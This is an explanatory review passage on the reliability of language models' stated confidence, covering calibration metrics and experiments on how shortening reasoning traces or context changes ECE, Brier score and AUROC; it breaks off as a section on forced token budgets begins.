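# How reliable are language models' confidence reports when reasoning or context is reduced?

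## What a confidence report is and how its reliability is measured

A language model is a program that writes text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. When someone asks a model a question and adds "how sure are you?", the reply usually contains a figure such as 90% or a phrase such as "fairly confident". Researchers call this estimate of how likely the answer is to be correct "verbalised confidence". People use it to decide whether to check an answer. Software uses it to send doubtful questions to a stronger model or a human reviewer, or to withhold answers whose confidence falls below a threshold, which is called selective prediction.

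A model's confidence report is generated text, like the rest of its reply. Answers marked "90%" may not be right nine times in ten, so researchers have to collect many answers to questions with known solutions and count how many are right at each confidence level. Reports that are reliable when the model has reasoned at length over a complete document may not be reliable when someone cuts the reasoning short to save time or money, or supplies only part of the document.

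### Stated confidence, token probabilities and agreement between samples

The simplest way to get a verbalised confidence is to request it along with the answer. *Same Answer, Different Confidence* (Kim and Kang, 2026) asks for a best guess and the probability, from 0.0 to 1.0, that the guess is correct. *Reasoning Models Better Express Their Confidence* (Yoon, Kim and colleagues, 2025) offers ten labelled bins, from "Almost no chance (0–0.1)" to "Almost certain (0.9–1.0)". Other researchers get the answer in one conversation, then present the question and that answer in another and ask how likely the answer is to be correct. The wording of the request also matters, sometimes a great deal. Researchers can also ask for confidence before the model attempts the question, but the figure then means something different. *CALIBER* (2026) treats confidence before thinking as an estimate of whether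 the model can solve the question, and confidence after thinking as an estimate of whether this particular answer is correct.

A researcher with access to a model's token probabilities can calculate a confidence score without asking the model how confident it is. At each step, the model assigns a probability to every possible next token. The researcher takes the probabilities of the tokens in the answer and combines them, often using a geometric mean so that long answers don't score low merely because of their length.

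This number reflects wording as well as truth. "Paris" and "the city of Paris" are the same answer, but the model splits probability between them, and when a claim can be phrased many ways, each phrasing can get very little. Lin, Hilton and Evans (2022) raised this objection in *Teaching Models to Express Their Uncertainty in Words*. The number also depends on the text before the answer. Kim and Kang held the answers of five open models fixed and changed only the preceding text, from the bare question to the prompt that had produced the answer. Mean token confidence rose from 0.149 to 0.732. Providers of leading closed reasoning models generally don't expose these probabilities, as Mei, Zhang and colleagues (2025) note in *Reasoning about Uncertainty*.

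Agreement needs no special access. A researcher asks the same question $M$ more times, with some randomness in the generation, and counts how many of the new answers $\hat{a}_i$ match the original answer $a$:

$$C_{\text{agreement}} = \frac{1}{M}\sum_{i=1}^{M}\mathbb{1}[\hat{a}_i = a]$$

Semantic entropy is a refinement for free-text answers. It groups the samples by meaning and computes the spread across groups, $-\sum_k p_k \log p_k$, where $p_k$ is the share of samples in group $k$. Zero means every sample had the same meaning. Both measures take several times as much computation as a single answer, and both give a perfect score to a model that makes the same mistake every time.

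Stated confidence, agreement among samples, and probes don't all measure the same underlying quantity, at least in small models. Ghosh, Kumar and Garg (2026), in *Measurement Validity and Representation Dynamics of Confidence Signals in Large Language Models*, compared the three on the same questions in five Qwen2.5 models of up to 7 billion parameters. They measured agreement among ten samples, and their probe was a simple classifier trained on the model's internal activations. Agreement and the probe correlated moderately in most cases, but stated confidence barely correlated with either (0.086 overall). A finding about one signal therefore doesn't necessarily apply to another, which matters for experiments on shortened reasoning because they use all three.

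### Early work, 2022–2023

The early studies are dated and tested models far weaker than current ones, but the methods and most of the vocabulary come from them.

Lin and colleagues introduced the term "verbalized probability". They fine-tuned GPT-3 on addition and subtraction problems to write a confidence after each answer, using the model's own accuracy on that type of problem as the training target. On new questions with several correct answers ("name any prime number below 208"), the stated confidence had a mean squared error of 22.0%, against 37.4% for the token probability of the answer. On multiplication and division, token probability did better, with an error of 10.4% against 15.5%. Stated confidence therefore generalised somewhat to new types of question, but it wasn't consistently better than token probability.

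In *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*, Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues (2022) first had a model answer a question. A second prompt then presented that response as a proposed answer with the options "(A) True" and "(B) False", and the researchers used the probability of the "(A)" token as the model's confidence, which they called P(True). The model judges its own answer, but its confidence is calculated from token probabilities rather than written in the text. P(True) was poorly calibrated and hovered near 50% without worked examples in the prompt, but its calibration was reasonably good with twenty examples. The researchers also trained an extra output, P(IK), for "I know", to predict from the question alone whether the model would answer correctly. They tried having the model write this prediction as a percentage, but saw no major gains in early experiments and did not pursue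 it.

Asking models for their confidence became attractive when companies began training chat models with reinforcement learning from human feedback, which uses people's ratings to shape the model's replies but distorts its token probabilities. Kadavath and colleagues could largely correct this distortion with a single adjustment to the probabilities, but that requires access to them. In *Just Ask for Calibration*, Tian, Mitchell and colleagues (2023) found that in models with this training, stated confidence was often better calibrated than probabilities estimated from samples.

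In *Can LLMs Express Their Uncertainty?*, Xiong, Hu and colleagues (2023) tested several ways of asking models for their confidence, using eight datasets and a range of models up to GPT-4. The models mostly stated confidence between 80% and 100%, usually in multiples of five. On school mathematics, their answers at each confidence level were correct much less often than the stated percentage. No way of asking was best in every case.

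In *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* (2026), models stated an average confidence of 88% across all question sets. Multiples of five still made up 91.4% of the figures from ordinary chat models, compared with 61.1% from reasoning models, which write out intermediate steps before answering. Stated confidence also tracked the actual chance of being right much more closely in the five reasoning models (an average correlation of 0.94) than in the others (0.48). But the two groups were different models with different training, so the comparison doesn't show whether the reasoning itself is responsible or what would happen without it.

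### Calibration, the overconfidence gap and the standard scores

Take a set of $N$ questions. For question $j$, let $c_j$ be the confidence, between 0 and 1, and let $z_j$ be 1 if the answer is correct and 0 if not. Calibration is agreement between stated confidence and the share of answers that are correct at that confidence. Guo, Pleiss and colleagues (2017), in *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, give the standard example: of 100 predictions with confidence 0.8, we expect 80 to be right. Perfect calibration means that this holds at every level:

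$$P(z = 1 \mid c = p) = p \quad \text{for all } p \in [0,1]$$

The crudest check compares two averages. The overconfidence gap is mean confidence minus accuracy:

$$\text{gap} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{j=1}^{N} c_j \;-\; \frac{1}{N}\sum_{j=1}^{N} z_j$$

A negative gap means underconfidence. *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* reports an example from one part of a test called LifeEval, where stated confidence was 80.5% on answers that had a 92.0% chance of being right. The gap can hide errors because opposite errors cancel. A model that is 20 points overconfident on hard questions and 20 points underconfident on an equal number of easy ones has a gap of zero.

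Expected calibration error (ECE) prevents most of that cancelling. It sorts answers into bins $B_1, \dots, B_M$ by confidence, takes the distance between mean confidence and accuracy within each bin, and averages the distances, weighted by bin size:

$$\text{ECE} = \sum_{m=1}^{M} \frac{|B_m|}{N}\,\bigl|\text{acc}(B_m) - \text{conf}(B_m)\bigr|$$

ECE is never smaller than the size of the gap, and equals it when confidence is too high in every bin or too low in every bin. It also depends on how the answers are binned. Guo and colleagues used bins of equal width, while Kadavath and colleagues used ten bins with equal numbers of answers. When Ghosh and colleagues went from fifteen bins to ten, the ECE of their internal probe fell from 0.050 to 0.034 on the same data. A difference of one or two percentage points between papers may therefore come only from the choice of bins.

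The Brier score needs no bins. It is the mean squared difference between confidence and outcome:

$$\text{Brier} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{j=1}^{N}(c_j - z_j)^2$$

A lower Brier score is better, and a constant forecast of 50% scores 0.25 regardless of the outcomes. The score's main advantage is that a forecaster can minimise its expected value only by stating the true probability. *ConfidenceBench* (2026) used it to rank 15 frontier models on 200 questions. The most accurate model was not the best calibrated, and several models with reasonable accuracy did worse than a calibrated random baseline.

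For forecasts that take a limited set of values, the Brier score splits into three parts:

$$\text{Brier} = \underbrace{\sum_m \tfrac{|B_m|}{N}\bigl(\text{conf}_m - \text{acc}_m\bigr)^2}_{\text{reliability}} \;-\; \underbrace{\sum_m \tfrac{|B_m|}{N}\bigl(\text{acc}_m - \text{acc}\bigr)^2}_{\text{resolution}} \;+\; \underbrace{\text{acc}\,(1-\text{acc})}_{\text{uncertainty}}$$

Reliability is the squared form of calibration error, so lower is better despite the name. Resolution measures how much accuracy varies across confidence levels. The last term depends only on overall accuracy and is largest when half the answers are right.

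AUROC ignores the level of the figures and looks only at their order. It is the chance that a random correct answer received higher confidence than a random wrong one, with ties counting half:

$$\text{AUROC} = P(c^{+} > c^{-}) + \tfrac{1}{2}P(c^{+} = c^{-})$$

Here $c^{+}$ is the confidence reported for a correct answer and $c^{-}$ the confidence reported for a wrong one. An AUROC of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect separation. In *Beyond Calibration* (2026), Claude Sonnet 4.6 reported its confidence on mathematics problems before and after solving them. The AUROC was 0.500 before and 0.791 after, each plus or minus about 0.09.

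### Why calibration and AUROC can move in opposite directions

Calibration concerns the level of the confidence figures and AUROC concerns their order, so either can easily change without the other. In a test by Xiong and colleagues, GPT-4 was prompted to reason step by step through a set of school mathematics problems. It answered 93.6% correctly and stated 100% confidence in every answer. Its ECE was 0.064, which looks excellent, but its AUROC was necessarily 0.5, because identical figures can't distinguish the 6.4% of wrong answers from the right ones.

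More generally, a model can get an ECE of exactly zero by stating its overall accuracy as its confidence every time, as Wang, Luo and colleagues (2026) point out in *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models*. Training can push a model towards this. Wang and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B with a reward for correct answers minus a penalty equal to the squared error of its confidence. ECE fell during training, but AUROC did not rise. The model had shifted its stated confidence between a few frequently used values until the average matched its accuracy.

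Rescaling also shows that calibration and separation are independent. *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026) describes four models whose stated confidence had an ECE between 0.16 and 0.27. A correction that mapped each stated level to the accuracy observed at that level reduced ECE to between 0.005 and 0.032. But the AUROC of the stated figures was only 0.53 to 0.60, and a correction that preserves the order of the figures can't improve that. Poor calibration is therefore easier to fix than poor separation, provided one has labelled answers from the same conditions in which the model will work. Rescaling can't fix poor separation because the stated figures lack the information needed to tell right answers from wrong ones.

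One score can also improve while the other gets worse. Yoon and colleagues compared the ordinary chat model GLM-4 with GLM-Z1, a reasoning model built on the same base, on hard multiple-choice mathematics. The reasoning model had the better Brier score (0.216 against 0.256) but the worse AUROC (0.633 against 0.681). The chat model did better on AUROC because overconfident chat models tended to state 95% confidence when the answer they had worked out was among the options, and 85% when it wasn't and they had to pick the nearest one. Both figures were much too high, but the higher one went with answers that were more likely to be correct. Yoon and colleagues call this an unearned advantage. That seems right if the score is meant to show how well a model assesses itself, but a system that only needs to rank answers would still benefit on multiple-choice questions.

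Ghosh and colleagues found the same tension between signals, on 842 questions where they had all three:

| Signal | ECE (10 bins) | Resolution | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stated confidence | 0.033 | 0.032 | 0.171 |
| Internal probe | 0.034 | 0.052 | 0.152 |
| Agreement among samples | 0.068 | 0.064 | 0.147 |

Stated confidence ties for the best expected calibration error (ECE), but its resolution is the worst by a factor of two, and it also does worst on the Brier score. After recalibration, the stated figures stayed close to the average accuracy, which keeps ECE low but gives little information about which answers are correct.

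Shortening a model's reasoning could plausibly produce a split of this kind. If the model makes only a few random errors with full reasoning, its stated confidence won't distinguish them from correct answers. With less reasoning, the new errors may fall mostly on hard questions where the model already states lower confidence. AUROC would then rise, even though stated confidence would become far too high overall.

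### Reasoning models and the ways to shorten their reasoning

A reasoning model is a language model trained, usually by reinforcement learning, to write a long reasoning trace, or chain of thought, before its final answer. Special markers typically enclose the trace, and many products hide it from the user. Yoon and colleagues distinguish these traces less by their length than by their content, which includes trying alternatives, checking results and backtracking.

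Once a reasoning trace has settled on an answer, writing it down is close to copying, so the probabilities of the answer's tokens may be high whether or not the trace was sound. *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness* (2026) reports that token probabilities separated right from wrong answers better than stated confidence did in ordinary models, but stated confidence did better in four of seven comparisons in reasoning models. The paper gives a similar explanation for this reversal. When uncertainty is spread along the trace, asking the model for its confidence is one of the few remaining options that take little compute.

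Long traces are slow and cost money, and there are several ways to reduce them:

- An empty thinking block. The software writes the marker that opens the trace and the marker that closes it, with nothing in between, and the model goes straight to its reply. Qwen3's "non-thinking" mode works like this. The reply itself can still contain step-by-step working, so an empty block doesn't mean no reasoning.
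- A forced cut. The software stops the trace partway, inserts the closing marker and prompts for an answer. Yoon and colleagues did this at successive points by adding the closing marker and the word "Answer:". When the cut comes at a set length, researchers call it budget forcing, a term that also covers the reverse move of appending "Wait" so that the model continues up to that length. The reasoning budget is the number of tokens the model may or must spend.
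- An effort setting. Some providers offer a low, medium or high control, which Mei and colleagues used in their experiments. The model still ends its own trace, only sooner at low effort.
- A prompt for brevity. *Calibration Drift Under Reasoning* (2026) set its budgets through instructions such as "Do not show intermediate reasoning." Whether the model complies is another matter, and a request not to show reasoning isn't quite a request not to do any.
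- An interruption. A user or program breaks in while the model is working and asks for the answer now, or adds a message that time is running out.

These ways of reducing reasoning aren't interchangeable as experiments. A forced cut may stop the trace in the middle of a calculation, so the unfinished work is visible in the text when the model states its confidence. At low effort the trace usually reaches some conclusion, and the text may give no sign that a longer trace would have ended differently. An interruption adds an explicit statement about time, which might lead a model to report lower confidence however far it had got. A fixed token limit removes most of the work on hard questions but leaves easy ones untouched if their traces were already short. I expect these differences to affect the results, which is one reason to be careful about pooling studies of "less reasoning".

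Context truncation removes part of the text that the model was supposed to answer from, such as half the pages of a contract, but doesn't limit the model's reasoning. It can be applied independently of shortened reasoning. When only the reasoning is shortened, the model still has everything it needs to answer correctly, and might have found the answer with more reasoning. If truncation has removed the relevant clause, more reasoning can't recover it, and the model should be only as confident as a guess or general knowledge justifies. Reliable confidence reports under one kind of reduction are therefore weak evidence of reliability under the other.

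### What should happen to confidence when accuracy falls

Suppose a model answers 100 questions with full reasoning. It gets 80 right and reports an average confidence of 85%, an overconfidence gap of 5 points. With less reasoning, it gets 60 right and reports an average confidence of 83%. Its confidence fell by only 2 points while its accuracy fell by 20, so the gap grew from 5 points to 23.

If mean confidence had fallen to 65%, the gap would not have changed. The answers would have been just as inaccurate, but the user would have had some warning. Accuracy is expected to fall when a model reasons less, and that drop is not in itself a failure of the confidence report.

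A mean of 65% can still hide very different reports. The model might state 65% for every question. Or it might state 90% for half of them, of which 43 out of 50 are right, and 40% for the other half, of which 17 out of 50 are right. Filling in the simplest figures for the other cases as well gives:

| Condition | Accuracy | Mean confidence | Gap | AUROC | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full reasoning, 85% on every question | 80% | 85% | 5 points | 0.50 | 0.163 |
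| Reduced, 83% on every question | 60% | 83% | 23 points | 0.50 | 0.293 |
| Reduced, 65% on every question | 60% | 65% | 5 points | 0.50 | 0.243 |
| Reduced, half at 90% and half at 40% | 60% | 65% | 5 points | 0.77 | 0.175 |

The last two rows have the same gap and the same ECE of 0.05. But the constant 65% doesn't help the user tell which 40 answers are wrong, whereas in the final row 33 of the 40 errors have the lower confidence figure.

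Between the first row and the third, the Brier score worsens from 0.163 to 0.243, although calibration and AUROC are the same. The whole increase comes from the uncertainty term, which rises from 0.16 to 0.24 because accuracy is lower. So a worse Brier score after the reasoning is cut doesn't by itself show that the confidence reports became less reliable.

An experiment therefore has to establish whether confidence falls as far as accuracy does, and whether it still separates right answers from wrong ones. Confidence may fall less than accuracy. Between an easier and a harder mathematics benchmark, the model that Wang and colleagues trained lost 39.1% in accuracy but only 9.7% in mean confidence. However, they varied the difficulty of the questions and did not cut the reasoning short. A reasoning trace that breaks off halfway may be a clearer sign that the answer is wrong than a hard question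 is.

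## Confidence measured at successive points in a reasoning trace

In a broader comparison, reasoning models reported their confidence more reliably than ordinary chat models. To find out why, Yoon and colleagues cut the same reasoning traces at successive points and made the model give an answer and a confidence at each one.

### Reasoning models against chat models

The comparison paired each of six reasoning models, of about 32 billion parameters, with a chat model built on the same base. One of the six, Qwen3, is a single model whose thinking mode can be turned on or off. The comparison used six sets of 1,000 questions each. Two sets contained short factual questions, from TriviaQA and NonambigQA, and four contained multiple-choice questions from the mathematical and non-mathematical parts of SuperGPQA and MMLU-Pro.

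The researchers instructed every model to reason step by step to an answer, assess its confidence in that answer, and then choose one of ten confidence bins. Three of the reasoning models rarely did the second step, so the researchers added a sentence beginning "Okay, now let's assess my overall thinking process" to the end of their traces and let them continue.

On TriviaQA, R1-Distill-Qwen-32B and the chat model Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct were about equally accurate (72.7% and 71.8%), but their expected calibration errors (ECE) were 0.042 and 0.129. The chat model put its confidence in one of the top two bins for more than 80% of the questions. R1-Distill used a wider range, and above 60% its stated confidence closely matched its accuracy. It rarely stated confidence below 55%, which hurt its calibration on NonambigQA, where it got only about half the answers right and its ECE was 0.195. Better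 accuracy doesn't explain why the reasoning models' confidence reports were more reliable on factual questions. GLM-Z1 was 7 points less accurate than GLM-4 on NonambigQA but still had the better ECE (0.209 against 0.246) and AUROC (0.721 against 0.643).

Yoon and colleagues report in their published abstract that reasoning models were strictly better calibrated than their counterparts in 33 of 36 settings, where a setting is one reasoning model on one dataset. The preprint's full tables support that count for the Brier score and AUROC. The count drops to 32 when ECE is included, because R1-Distill had a slightly worse ECE than its counterpart on MMLU-Pro mathematics (0.105 against 0.094).

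In the preprint's main results, the figures for Qwen3's thinking mode are identical to those for QwQ, a different model, to the third decimal place on all six datasets. This is almost certainly a copying error. The duplicated figures probably belong to QwQ, because elsewhere the preprint gives Qwen3 an accuracy of 0.742 on TriviaQA, not the repeated 0.768. Without the Qwen3 pair, the reasoning model is better on all three metrics in 26 of 30 settings.

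Excluding that pair would remove the only comparison that uses the same weights with and without thinking. However, Yoon and colleagues also tested Qwen3 with two other confidence formats, and those results show no such duplication. When the model gave only a phrase such as "Highly likely", turning thinking on reduced ECE on TriviaQA from 0.169 to 0.079 and raised AUROC from 0.673 to 0.778. Gains on NonambigQA were similar in size. When the model gave only a probability, AUROC again rose on both datasets, but ECE on NonambigQA barely changed (0.379 without thinking, 0.380 with it).

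The bare-probability format also removed most of R1-Distill's calibration advantage. Its ECE on TriviaQA was 0.184, close to the chat model's 0.195, although its AUROC was still clearly higher (0.806 against 0.735). So reasoning models' advantage in separating right from wrong answers on factual questions holds across formats, but their calibration advantage depends a good deal on the format.

*VMMU* (2025), a benchmark of Vietnamese questions with images, provides some evidence from closed models. It asked for confidence in a second turn. OpenAI's reasoning model o3 stated an average confidence of 56.7% and had an ECE of 17.7%, while the chat model GPT-4.1 stated 96.8% and had an ECE of 48.2%. But o3 was also more accurate, and the two models differ in many ways besides reasoning.

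### Cutting the trace at eleven points

To see whether the trace itself improves the confidence report, Yoon and colleagues proceeded as follows:

1. They let the model answer each question in full and kept its trace.
2. They made eleven versions of the trace, containing the first 0%, 10%, 20% and so on up to 100% of its tokens.
3. They added the closing marker and "Answer:" to each version, so that the model had to answer at once and state its confidence. For chat models, which have no closing marker, they added only "Answer:".
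4. They calculated ECE, the Brier score and AUROC at each cut, and fitted a straight line to each measure to see whether it changed steadily along the trace.

In one of their examples, the question is which Athenian reformer set up the council of 500. R1-Distill correctly answered Cleisthenes at every point where the trace was cut off. Its confidence rose after a supporting detail appeared in the trace, fell when Pericles came up as an alternative, and rose again once he was ruled out.

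Across the two factual datasets, the reasoning models' confidence reports improved steadily as the trace went on. On TriviaQA, R1-Distill's AUROC rose by about 0.008 per tenth of the trace and GLM-Z1's by about 0.026. The reasoning models' trends were all statistically significant except Qwen3's in ECE. The chat models mostly showed no significant trend, and some of the significant trends were toward worse confidence reports. On NonambigQA, the chat models from the Qwen2.5, GLM-4 and Qwen3 families had their best Brier scores with no trace. Writing out steps before answering is therefore not enough to improve a confidence report.

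R1-Distill's confidence was much less reliable with no reasoning trace than with the full trace. On TriviaQA, removing the trace raised ECE from 0.042 to 0.150 and lowered AUROC from 0.782 to 0.689, while accuracy fell from 0.727 to 0.697. On NonambigQA, ECE rose from 0.195 to 0.359 and AUROC fell from 0.749 to 0.618, while accuracy fell from 0.491 to 0.457.

Accuracy on TriviaQA dropped by only 3 points, which makes this strong evidence about the confidence reports. After a large drop, it would be hard to tell how much of the rise in ECE came from harder conditions and how much from worse reports. If the model had stated the same confidence levels as before and they were uniformly too high, ECE would have risen by about 3 points, but it rose by nearly 11.

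The Brier score on NonambigQA supports the same conclusion more clearly. It worsened from 0.241 with the full trace to 0.365 without it, while its uncertainty term barely changed (0.250 to 0.248), so almost all of the worsening came from the confidence reports. A model that always reported 50% confidence would have scored 0.25. By this measure, the reports with a full trace were only slightly better than that baseline, and those without a trace were much worse.

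Confidence also seems to have risen when the trace was missing. If stated confidence exceeded accuracy at every confidence level, mean confidence equals accuracy plus ECE, which gives about 69% on NonambigQA with the full trace and 82% without it. Users would have seen higher confidence in answers they had less reason to trust.

These results may not extend to tasks such as long calculations. The researchers chose factual questions because cutting the trace has little effect on accuracy there. On a long calculation it would have a large effect, and the model might also have a more obvious reason for doubt. R1-Distill provides clearer evidence than GLM-Z1, whose accuracy was less stable, with a fitted slope on TriviaQA that implies a gain of about 9 points over the whole trace. The cuts were also percentages of each trace's length, so a long trace kept more tokens at the 10% cut than a short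 one did, which would not happen under a fixed token limit.

The 0% cut also differs from the confidence before thinking that *CALIBER* describes. At the 0% cut, the model answers without any reasoning and then reports its confidence in that answer.

Signals other than stated confidence behave differently along the trace. *What Characterizes Effective Reasoning?* (2025) cut traces at 0%, 25%, 50% and 75% and sampled eight answers at each cut. The samples converged on one answer at about the same rate whether that answer was right or wrong. *The Cost of Reasoning* (2026) tracked the probability that a vision-language model, Qwen3-VL-8B, gave to its eventual answer on visual mathematics problems. This probability also rose about equally for right and wrong answers. A model can evidently converge on an answer without good reasons for it. But growing commitment to right and wrong answers alike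 would not produce the rise in AUROC seen for stated confidence.

The point in a trace where token probabilities are most informative may also depend on how the model was trained. In *Post-Training Shifts Confidence*, Li, Du and colleagues (2026) trained one 7-billion-parameter model in several ways and measured how concentrated its next-token probabilities were along the trace. After reinforcement learning, this measure became informative only once the model had committed to an approach. After on-policy distillation, in which a stronger model guides the smaller one token by token on the smaller one's own traces, it was informative early on, but later in the trace wrong solutions could have more concentrated probabilities than right ones. Cutting two differently trained models' traces at the same point could therefore make token probabilities seem informative for one model and uninformative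 for the other.

### Which parts of the trace matter

To find out what in the trace improves the confidence report, Yoon and colleagues edited R1-Distill's completed traces and had the model answer again from the edited text. In one version, they removed the explicit assessment of confidence at the end. In another, GPT-4.1 removed or rephrased hedges such as "I think" and "maybe" but kept the reasoning steps. In a third, GPT-4.1 rewrote the trace to go directly to the answer, without alternatives or backtracking.

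| Trace | TriviaQA ECE | TriviaQA AUROC | NonambigQA ECE | NonambigQA AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.042 | 0.782 | 0.195 | 0.749 |
| No confidence assessment | 0.063 | 0.763 | 0.187 | 0.718 |
| No hedging | 0.109 | 0.837 | 0.262 | 0.784 |
| No alternatives or backtracking | 0.161 | 0.734 | 0.341 | 0.728 |
| No trace | 0.150 | 0.689 | 0.359 | 0.618 |

Accuracy stayed within a point of the original in all three edited versions, so again the changes are mostly in the reports.

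Dropping the confidence assessment made little difference. Most of the useful information was already in the model's work on the question.

Removing the hedges worsened calibration but improved the separation between right and wrong answers. On TriviaQA, the model then almost always stated 95% or 65% confidence, and its answers were generally right at 95% and wrong at 65%. Yoon and colleagues attribute the higher AUROC to the use of only two bins. That can't fully explain it, because merging confidence levels lowers AUROC whenever higher levels correspond to higher accuracy. The original, more varied figures must have ranked some answers in the wrong order. Hedging seems to lower confidence overall, but it isn't applied very precisely to the answers that are more likely to be wrong.

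Work on the wording of traces fits this reading. Gani, Meskin and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Faithful Confidence Expression in Large Reasoning Models*, scored how decisive the language of each reasoning step was, from 0 to 1. An 8-billion-parameter model distilled from DeepSeek-R1 averaged 0.83 on competition mathematics, where it got 63% right, and 0.68 on the expert questions of Humanity's Last Exam, where it got 6% right. Its language became more tentative on the harder questions, but by much less than its accuracy fell. They also compared the wording with three estimates of the model's internal confidence and found that reasoning training alone did not bring the two closer, though the three estimates disagreed considerably on the same traces.

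The linear rewrite damaged calibration the most. On TriviaQA, ECE was slightly worse with it than with no trace at all. In one of the paper's examples, the question is which country's highest order is the Order of the Elephant. The original trace contains Denmark as a first suggestion, four alternatives (Britain, Canada, Sweden and Norway), and a remark that the model might be confusing the order with another. The rewrite removes the alternatives and the remark, leaving a statement that the order is associated with Denmark and the Danish royal family, and the conclusion that the answer is Denmark.

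GPT-4.1 was also instructed to remove hedging from the linear version, so this ablation does not isolate the effect of exploration. A fairer comparison is with the trace that had lost only its hedges. Relative to that trace, removing alternatives and backtracking raised ECE from 0.109 to 0.161 on TriviaQA and from 0.262 to 0.341 on NonambigQA, and AUROC fell on both. Exploration therefore seems to matter in itself, although the linear traces were also much shorter. If the result generalises, a brief trace containing only the argument for the answer may be little better for calibration than no trace, and a request to reason briefly could easily produce such traces.

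### Slow thinking by example, and longer traces by force

If exploring alternatives improves confidence reports, it should also help chat models. Yoon and colleagues put three of R1-Distill's traces into the prompts of three chat models as examples to imitate. All three models improved on every calibration metric on both datasets. GLM-4 improved the most. Its ECE on TriviaQA fell from 0.150 to 0.029, and its AUROC rose from 0.631 to 0.796.

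This result looks somewhat better than it should because the baseline prompt asked for the answer and the confidence in separate turns. GLM-4 had done better with the original single-turn prompt (an ECE of 0.084). The gains over single-turn prompting are mostly smaller, and Qwen2.5-Instruct's AUROC on NonambigQA fell from 0.720 to 0.696. In their published abstract, Yoon and colleagues describe the test as "fully isolating slow thinking" as the source of the improvement. That claim is too strong, because the examples contained hedging as well as exploration, and a chat model could become less overconfident just by copying their tone. The test does show that a model can get much of the benefit from its prompt, without further training.

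Yoon and colleagues also extended the reasoning models' traces by appending "Wait," and letting the models continue, but this did not reliably improve calibration further. They conclude that the quality of the reasoning matters more than the amount, which fits the ablations. A model that has already considered the plausible answers to a factual question may also have nothing useful left to do. Other studies disagree about the effect of longer reasoning. *Read Your Own Mind* (2025) found that forcing DeepSeek R1-32B to reason at length improved its stated confidence even on fact retrieval, while *Calibration Drift Under Reasoning* found that larger reasoning budgets made models more overconfident.

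### Distillation and reinforcement learning

Reasoning models differ from chat models in their training as well as in the text they write. In *Thinking Out Loud*, Zeng, Xuan and colleagues (2025) tried to separate the effects of two stages of that training. The first is distillation, here meaning fine-tuning on traces written by a stronger reasoning model, and the second is reinforcement learning that rewards correct results. They compared Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, R1-Distill-Qwen-32B and Skywork-OR1-32B, whose developers trained the distilled model further with reinforcement learning on mathematics. Each model stated its confidence as a percentage.

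| Questions | Model | Accuracy | ECE | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME (competition mathematics) | Chat | 9.7% | 0.752 | 0.695 |
| | Distilled | 65.7% | 0.240 | 0.813 |
| | Distilled, then reinforcement learning | 51.3% | 0.183 | 0.928 |
| GPQA-Diamond (graduate-level science) | Chat | 39.4% | 0.411 | 0.603 |
| | Distilled | 62.6% | 0.217 | 0.798 |
| | Distilled, then reinforcement learning | 63.6% | 0.174 | 0.790 |
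| SimpleQA (obscure facts) | Chat | 5.3% | 0.623 | 0.615 |
| | Distilled | 7.3% | 0.702 | 0.611 |
| | Distilled, then reinforcement learning | 6.8% | 0.624 | 0.615 |

Zeng and colleagues conclude that distillation improves calibration on reasoning tasks and that reinforcement learning improves it further. On AIME, though, most of the first improvement probably came from higher accuracy rather than better confidence reports. Adding ECE to accuracy again gives a rough estimate of mean confidence, about 85% for the chat model and 90% for the distilled one. The distilled model was at least as confident as the chat model, but it solved more of the problems. After reinforcement learning, by contrast, mean confidence fell to about 70%, and ECE improved even though accuracy fell. The rise in AUROC at both stages is also harder to attribute to accuracy alone.

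On obscure facts, where reasoning barely helped accuracy, distillation made calibration worse and reinforcement learning only restored it to its original level. The reasoning models had also largely stopped declining to answer. Across two factual benchmarks, SimpleQA and FreshQA, the 32B chat model left 2,492 questions unattempted, the distilled model 76 and the reinforcement-learning model 63. On the questions that only the reasoning models attempted, the distilled model was right 3.7% of the time with an ECE of 0.717, so its stated confidence was therefore roughly 75%. The much larger DeepSeek-R1 did better, with an ECE of 0.324 on SimpleQA, against 0.515 for the chat model DeepSeek-V3.

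This seems to contradict Yoon and colleagues, who found R1-Distill better calibrated than the same Qwen2.5 chat model on factual questions. The confidence format probably explains part of the difference. When they had the models report bare probabilities on NonambigQA, R1-Distill's ECE was 0.380 and the chat model's was 0.374, so R1-Distill had no advantage even on questions easier than SimpleQA's. Also, a model whose stated confidence rarely falls below 55% will appear reasonably calibrated if it gets 70% of its answers right, but very badly calibrated if it gets 7% right. I therefore don't expect the good calibration on TriviaQA to carry over to questions about which a model knows very little.

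Reinforcement learning doesn't always help either. *Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence* (2026) trained Qwen3-8B, in non-thinking mode, with rewards for correct answers alone. Mean confidence rose from about 0.88 to above 0.98, and overconfidence increased. *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (2026) likewise reports that a model rewarded for correctness alone remained miscalibrated. Fine-tuning directly for calibration reduced ECE on unfamiliar types of question from 46.9% to 25.5%, but AUROC fell from 0.657 to 0.612. The results in *Thinking Out Loud* may be better because its models already produced long, exploratory traces before reinforcement learning, though none of these experiments tests that directly.

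Zeng and colleagues also found that longer traces on the science questions went with lower accuracy and lower stated confidence, while ECE stayed fairly flat up to about 10,000 tokens. The models chose these lengths themselves, and a hard question can cause both a long trace and a doubtful answer, so this result doesn't show that shortening a trace raises confidence. To test how shortening a trace affects the confidence report, experimenters need to set the length themselves.

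## Forced token budgets and the comparison with repeated sampling

In *Read Your Own Mind*, Jakub Podolak and Rajeev Verma set a reasoning model's budget at levels from zero to about 3,500 tokens and asked for an answer and a confidence at each level. They also compared the model's stated confidence with semantic entropy calculated from ten short answers. Sampling also uses tokens, so the comparison helps show whether tokens improve a confidence estimate more when the model uses them for reasoning.

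### How the budgets worked

Podolak and Verma tested DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B, the same model that Yoon and colleagues' experiments call R1-Distill. They used 270 questions from five datasets: 99 from GSM8K (school mathematics), 66 from TriviaQA, 40 from SimpleQA, 39 from MMLU (exam questions) and 26 from AIME 2024 (competition mathematics). They removed the answer options from the MMLU questions and dropped any question that made no sense without its options, a figure or a passage. They classed 134 of the questions as mathematical reasoning and 126 as fact retrieval.

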